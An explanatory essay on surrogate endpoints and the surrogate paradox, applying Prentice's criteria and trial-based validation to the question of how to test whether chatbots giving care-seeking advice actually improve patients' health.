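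Abnormal heart rhythms, which the drugs were meant to prevent, killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 in the comparison group. Non-fatal problems such as fainting and heart failure were about equally common in both groups, so a trial that measured only those problems would have missed the danger. The researchers could not explain why the drugs were deadly.

The extra beats really did predict death. The mistake was to assume that a drug that removed them would also remove the risk.

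### Prentice's conditions

In the year the first CAST results appeared, Prentice (1989) proposed a strict criterion for surrogates in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*. Under this criterion, a measure counts as a surrogate only if a valid test of whether the treatment affects it is also a valid test of whether the treatment affects the true outcome.

*Z* is the treatment a patient gets, *S* the surrogate and *T* the patient outcome. *Carotid intimal-media thickness as a surrogate for cardiovascular disease events* sets out Prentice's approach as four conditions, which look like this in symbols:

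1. The treatment affects the outcome: P(T | Z) ≠ P(T).
2. The treatment affects the surrogate: P(S | Z) ≠ P(S).
3. The surrogate predicts the outcome: P(T | S) ≠ P(T).
4. Among patients with the same value of the surrogate, the treatment makes no further difference to the outcome: P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S).

The vertical bar means "given", so P(T | S) is the probability of an outcome for patients with a known value of the surrogate. Prentice wrote the conditions for outcomes that happen at some point in time, such as death, and used the rate at which they occur rather than a single probability.

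The fourth condition is by far the hardest to meet, because it requires the treatment's whole effect on health to pass through the surrogate. The heart drugs did not meet it, so they must have affected patients in some way that the count of extra beats did not capture.

Whether a surrogate meets the conditions also depends on which treatments the trial compares. In Prentice's example, records of how much people smoke might be a good surrogate for lung cancer in a trial of two anti-smoking courses, but would be useless in a trial of a drug that prevents lung cancer without affecting how much they smoke. Similarly, a measure that works for comparing nurses with GPs might not work for comparing chatbots.

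Later statisticians admired the conditions but found them hard to apply. Molenberghs (2002) notes that they are not straightforward to verify, and *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls the main requirement a very high and probably unrealistic standard. To confirm the fourth condition, researchers must show that no difference remains between the groups, and a small trial can easily miss a difference that exists. They also need data on the patient outcome, which the proxy was meant to make unnecessary.

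### Accuracy on vignettes and appropriateness of care

A tool's accuracy on vignettes cannot be a surrogate endpoint, because it is measured on the tool rather than on patients. People in the control group don't use the tool, so a trial has no score for them to compare with the other group's.

At most, vignette accuracy could predict which tools will improve people's health more. To test this, researchers would have to run several trials with different models, or one large trial with a separate group for each model, and check whether the more accurate models led to better outcomes. With only three or four models, an apparent pattern could easily be due to chance. The closest existing evidence is not encouraging, since results from exam questions and simulated patients poorly predicted how people in the Oxford experiment did with the models.

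The appropriateness of a person's action is a much better candidate for a proxy. Everyone in a trial does something, even if they only stay in bed, and doctors can judge whether it suited the illness without knowing who had access to the model. The action is also several steps closer to health than the model's recommendation.

The appropriateness of a patient's choice of care could still fail Prentice's fourth condition. Suppose two people are having a stroke and both go to hospital, but one spends an hour talking to a chatbot first. Both made the appropriate choice, but the one who delayed may end up much more disabled.

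The category of wrong choices is also too broad. It includes both going to an emergency department with a cold and staying at home with a bleed around the brain. If a tool makes the first mistake less common and the second more common, people who choose wrongly will be in more danger with the tool than without it.

Prentice describes the same difficulty in cancer trials. If the surrogate records only whether a tumour disappeared, two treatments may look equally good even though one shrinks far more of the remaining tumours. Prentice suggests using more categories. For care advice, the most useful distinction to add is how serious the illness was.

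### How better choices can lead to worse health

*Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) describes the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment improves a proxy measure (the surrogate) on average, and improving the surrogate is good for health on average, yet the treatment makes health worse.

The table shows how it could happen with care advice, using invented numbers for 1,000 people.

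| | People | Right choice without the tool | Right choice with the tool |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Non-urgent problem | 980 | 400 | 700 |
| Emergency | 20 | 18 | 13 |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 418 (41.8%) | 713 (71.3%) |

The share of right choices rises by almost 30 percentage points, but missed emergencies rise from two to seven. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the risk of death or lasting damage is 10% for people who get prompt treatment and 20% for those who don't. The expected number of people who die or suffer lasting damage then rises from 2.2 to 2.7 per 1,000.

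A tool could produce these results if its developers had worked hard to cut unnecessary visits. Current chatbots are less likely to cause this problem because they tend to recommend too much care rather than too little. But if a developer responded to complaints about over-triage by making every recommendation a little less urgent, the tool might well cause it, even though its accuracy on a typical set of vignettes would rise.

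The example violates Prentice's fourth condition. Among people who chose wrongly, 2 of the 582 without the tool had an emergency, compared with 7 of the 287 with it, so a wrong choice was about seven times as likely to be dangerous with the tool.

*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives three conditions that together rule out the paradox. Better surrogate values must go with better outcomes, the treatment must not worsen the surrogate, and patients with the same surrogate value must do at least as well with the treatment as without it. The example fails the third condition because of the people who chose wrongly.

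This proxy also fails the requirement that better values go with better outcomes. Without the tool, we would expect 1.8 bad outcomes among the 418 people who chose the right place for care and 0.4 among the 582 who chose the wrong one, because most of the emergencies were in the first group. A researcher who ignored severity could wrongly conclude that going to the right place harms people.

Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk*, describe three ways in which the paradox can arise, and each could occur with care advice:

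- The treatment improves the surrogate in some patients and affects the health of others. In the example, people with minor problems make better choices and people with emergencies come to harm.
- The treatment has a separate harmful effect. A chatbot might send more people to the right place but leave them less willing to take the medicine they are given there.
- Something else influences both the surrogate and the outcome. People with a car and a good family doctor may choose better and also be healthier, in which case improving other people's choices would help less than the figures suggest.

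A good average effect can also hide harm to a minority. *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026) cites a method for estimating the smallest and largest share of people who could be harmed despite a good result on the surrogate.

### Counting emergencies separately

In the invented example, a researcher who counted missed emergencies would have seen the danger, and with a much smaller trial. By the formula in the previous section, detecting a rise in the share missed from 10% to 35% would take about 40 emergencies in each group, or about 2,000 people per group if 2% of users have an emergency. Detecting the rise in bad outcomes from 2.2 to 2.7 per 1,000 would take about 150,000 people per group.

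The smaller trial works only if the researchers find every emergency, including those among people who stayed at home. They would also have to count unnecessary visits, so that a tool could not score well by telling everyone to go to hospital.

One way to combine the two is to decide how many wrong choices about minor problems are as bad as one missed emergency. If that number is *w*, then:

harm without the tool = 580 + 2w

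harm with the tool = 280 + 7w

The two are equal when *w* is 60. If a missed emergency is more than 60 times as bad as a wrong choice about a cold, the tool does more harm than good.

Only one in ten of these missed emergencies leads to a death or lasting damage that prompt care would have prevented, so a weight of 60 treats one such outcome as equal to 600 wrong choices about minor problems. Many people would choose a higher weight, particularly if most of the wrong choices were only unnecessary GP appointments. There is no correct value, so researchers should publish the counts separately and let readers apply their own weights.

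### Checking a surrogate across many trials

Since Prentice's conditions are so hard to confirm in one trial, Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues proposed in 2000 that researchers should combine many. Each trial has to measure both the surrogate and the patient outcome. For trial *i*, the researchers estimate the treatment's effect on the surrogate (ΔSᵢ) and its effect on the outcome (ΔTᵢ). They then check how well the first predicts the second:

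R²(trial) = 1 − (variation in ΔT that the surrogate leaves unexplained) ÷ (total variation in ΔT)

A value of 1 means the surrogate results predict the effect on health perfectly, and a value of 0 means they do not predict it at all.

R²(individual) measures how strongly the surrogate and the outcome are associated in individual patients. It can be high even when R²(trial) is low. For example, in every trial, people who went to the right place for care might do better than those who did not, even though the tools that improved people's choices most had no greater effect on their health than the other tools.

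A surrogate used for checkpoint inhibitors, cancer drugs that help the immune system attack tumours, did poorly in this kind of comparison. *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes* reports that the drugs' effects on the time before the cancer grew or the patient died had a correlation of only 0.42 with their effects on overall survival, with a plausible range of 0.04 to 0.81.

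Weir and Taylor describe a more practical figure, the surrogate threshold effect. This is the smallest improvement in the surrogate from which researchers can conclude that patients' health also improved. For example, a care-advice tool might have to raise the share of emergency patients who go straight to hospital by at least 15 percentage points before researchers could be confident that it saved lives.

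Even a strong relationship does not remove all risk. Shafie Khorassani and colleagues show that the paradox can still occur when the treatment's effects are small, because a small benefit in one trial could easily become a small harm in the next. They also warn that the risk may differ between groups of patients, so a surrogate that worked in earlier trials could mislead in a new population. For instance, a measure that researchers had checked in people who had already booked an appointment might not work for people alone at home at night.

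Nobody can yet calculate these figures for chatbots that advise patients on where to seek care, because the necessary trials do not exist.

### When a proxy is good enough

Until such trials exist, researchers have to judge a proxy by how much of the path from advice to health they already understand. A proxy for the effect of care advice is defensible when five conditions hold.

1. **Real users.** People with their own symptoms used the tool, in their own words, and the researchers know what similar people did without it.
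2. **Following by severity.** The researchers know how often people followed the advice in emergencies, as well as on average.
3. **Errors weighted by harm.** The measure counts a missed emergency as worse than an unnecessary appointment.
4. **Available care.** People who try to follow the advice can get the care it recommends in time.
5. **A proven link to health.** Good trials have shown that getting this care promptly improves patients' outcomes.

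In a trial about stroke, the share of patients who reach hospital in time for treatment could come close to standing in for their health. Clot-dissolving drugs help many stroke patients, they work better the sooner patients get them, and doctors normally give them only within about four and a half hours of the stroke. Suppose researchers randomly offered a chatbot to half of a large group of people at high risk of stroke, in a city with a good ambulance service and a specialist stroke unit. They could then compare what share of the people who had a stroke in each group reached the unit in time, including those who never arrived in the total.

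If the chatbot clearly raised that share, it would be reasonable to expect less disability. Some doubt would remain, because the people it persuaded might have had milder strokes than the patients in the drug trials. Some would also have strokes caused by bleeding, which these drugs make worse. The researchers would also need to check that the chatbot did not send too many people with migraines to the unit.

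The measure of appropriate care in ESSENCE, the Portuguese symptom checker study, does not meet the conditions, even though the study had real patients, records of their visits and a hospital network ready to treat them. The study had no control group, the doctors could not rate people who stayed at home, and the measure counted every inappropriate choice equally.

The ESSENCE figures are informative about where patients went, and a hospital could use them to plan its appointments, but they are not evidence about whether the patients were healthier.

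### Whether outcome trials take too long

Trials that measure health are slow. *Hard, harder, hardest* points out that long trials can hold back research, because scientists have to wait for the results to learn how to improve a treatment. If a chatbot saves lives, people may also die without it while the trial is running.

Language models make the problem worse because they change quickly. The Oxford experiment tested an OpenAI model that the company had phased out by the time the results drew public attention. A developer can reasonably ask why anyone should spend three years testing a product that will be in use for only one year.

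A trial might delay patients' access to a new drug. But people can go on using chatbots while researchers run trials, so waiting for the results mostly lacks this drawback.

Some of what a trial measures goes out of date faster than the rest. A new model may give better advice, but it does not shorten the drive to hospital, lower the bill or change how well treatment works. Researchers could therefore measure those later steps once and, whenever a developer releases a new version, retest only the earlier, quicker steps, such as the accuracy of the advice and how people respond to it.

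Rapid change in models is also a reason to be more careful with proxies. A proxy is valid only for the treatments it was checked on, so one that tracked health well for a cautious model might fail for a more reassuring successor. Developers who want to rely on proxies because their models change so fast would have to keep rechecking those proxies.

The objection is stronger when little can go wrong. If an update only makes instructions for treating a cold easier to read, testing whether people understand them is probably enough. When more is at stake, Weir and Taylor recommend greater use of conditional approval, in which authorities accept a surrogate at first and reassess the treatment after a trial of patient outcomes. The heart drugs show why the later trial can matter. Shafie Khorassani and colleagues write that their example drug was approved because it reduced abnormal heartbeats,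 and that only follow-up trials revealed the deaths.

### Study designs that could work

Researchers could recruit a large group of people before they fall ill and give a random half free access to a chatbot. They would then search hospital, GP and death records for everyone in both groups. The records would show what happened to people who never opened the chatbot and to people who stayed at home and got worse.

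The Sichuan hospital made its offer to randomly chosen patients who had already booked a doctor's appointment. A trial of care advice would have to make the offer earlier, perhaps on a web page where people look for help with a new symptom. If the researchers also used the page to ask people what they planned to do, they could tell how often the advice changed those plans.

As in Sichuan, many people would probably ignore the offer, and some in the control group would use a chatbot of their own. The trial would be most practical in a country with nearly complete national records and among people likely to need care, such as older people with heart disease.

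A company could randomly give some users a new version of its model and leave the rest with the old one. Everyone in the comparison would be a user, so non-users could not dilute the result. Companies routinely test product changes this way, though usually to learn what users like rather than how the changes affect their health.

Some Americans connect their medical records to ChatGPT. With their consent, researchers could use those records to compare emergency visits, hospital admissions and late diagnoses between the two versions. These people are probably not typical of all users, but randomly assigning them to a version would still make the comparison fair.

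This design can show that one version of a chatbot is safer than another, but not that either is better than no chatbot. The difference between two similar versions may also be too small to detect.

Hospitals could monitor missed emergencies by asking patients who turned out to have a stroke, sepsis or another dangerous condition whether they had consulted a chatbot in the two days before they arrived, and recording what it had advised. If the chatbot had told 10 of 200 such patients to wait before an update, and 30 of the next 200 after it, the hospitals could warn the developer within weeks.

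The warning would not prove that the chatbot had harmed anyone, since some of the patients might have waited anyway. Monitoring would also miss people who died at home unless researchers checked death records and the chatbot's logs. But monitoring is inexpensive, focuses on the errors that matter most, and can keep pace with new models.

Any of these studies could help protect patients by having staff contact those with the most serious problems. In a trial that the Mayo Clinic describes, patients filled in short surveys about symptoms such as pain, fatigue and anxiety. An automated system (not a language model) logged mild scores and sent self-care tips for moderate ones. For severe scores, it alerted a nurse or social worker, who then contacted the patient. In a chatbot trial, a nurse could similarly phone everyone the chatbot told to go to hospital.

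Involving a nurse would protect participants and help the researchers learn why some people had not gone for care. It would also change the treatment being tested, because the nurse would prompt some people to go. The result would then apply to a chatbot supported by a nurse, which most people don't have at home.

Research on one disease may produce useful results sooner than research across all symptoms. The Duke Clinical Research Institute will lead a national consortium to test AI agents for people with heart failure, according to Duke University School of Medicine's *DCRI to Lead National Consortium to Advance Safe, Scalable AI*. Patients with heart failure often need hospital treatment, so a trial of these patients could detect an effect on admissions with far fewer participants than a trial of chatbot users in general.

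### What hospitals and reviews measure now

Current reports mostly measure steps that come well before any effect on patients' health. In December 2026, the Duke Cancer Institute announced that it would extend an AI voice agent for its nurse triage line to all eight of its North Carolina sites. A pilot had cut the share of calls that went directly to triage nurses by nearly two thirds (Hughes, 2026, *Duke Cancer Institute to roll out AI agent to nurse triage line*).

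Yesil (2026), in *AI Voice Agents Cut Nurse Triage Workload*, gives the figures as 75% before and 26% after. The agent, called Sage, collects information from callers and filters out non-clinical requests. Duke expects it to save 7,200 hours of triage staff time a year, roughly the work of four full-time nurses.

Fewer calls could be good for patients if nurses spend the extra time on people who are seriously ill. But the number of calls would also fall if the agent mistook a dangerous symptom for a routine request. Yesil, a physician, warns that a drop in calls is not a proxy for safer decisions. He gives the example of a low-grade fever, which can be a sign of a life-threatening infection in a patient on chemotherapy. A more useful measure would be how long chemotherapy patients with a fever wait between their first call and their first dose of antibiotics, before and after the agent took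 over.

Research on hospital triage has a similar gap. Ashour and El-Banna (2026) conducted a meta-analysis of 27 studies of AI and remote triage. They pooled four studies of tools that predict which adults in an emergency department will deteriorate or need critical care, and found an average AUC of 0.874. This means that if we pick at random one patient who deteriorated or needed critical care and one who did not, the tool gives the first a higher risk score about 87% of the time.

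That is a good result, but the AUC measures only how well the score ranks patients. It stays the same whatever score the hospital chooses as the threshold for staff to act. If the threshold is too high, patients will deteriorate in the waiting room, and if it is too low, the queue will grow for everyone.

Ashour and El-Banna also projected that, under their assumptions, such tools would prevent 12 to 38 missed critical illnesses per 10,000 visits and cause 45 to 120 additional false alarms. They say the AUC does not establish better patient outcomes. The pooled tools advise hospital staff, so the result is even weaker evidence about chatbots that advise people at home.

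Studies of chatbots in ordinary use are even rarer. Only seven of the 286 studies (2.4%) in the review by Wang and colleagues documented how people used a chatbot outside a researcher's instructions.

### What health authorities ask for

Some of the clearest rules on surrogates come from the bodies that decide which treatments a health system will pay for, such as the UK's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE). According to Weir and Taylor, a company that relies on a surrogate must give NICE evidence that the surrogate predicts the final outcome, explain how it measured the relationship, and state how uncertain that relationship is. NICE also warns in its guidance that an association in individual patients is not enough on its own, especially if it comes from a single trial.

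Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care uses cut-off values for how strongly a surrogate, or proxy measure, must be related to patients' health. Weir and Taylor think the context should matter too. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* gives researchers a checklist for reporting surrogates clearly when they publish trials.

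A vignette score would not meet NICE's standard for claiming that a chatbot improves health, and appropriateness of care would need far more evidence than it has to serve as a proxy for health. But a company has to meet that standard only if it wants the health service to pay. People can use a general chatbot for free, so its developer may never have to show that it improves health.
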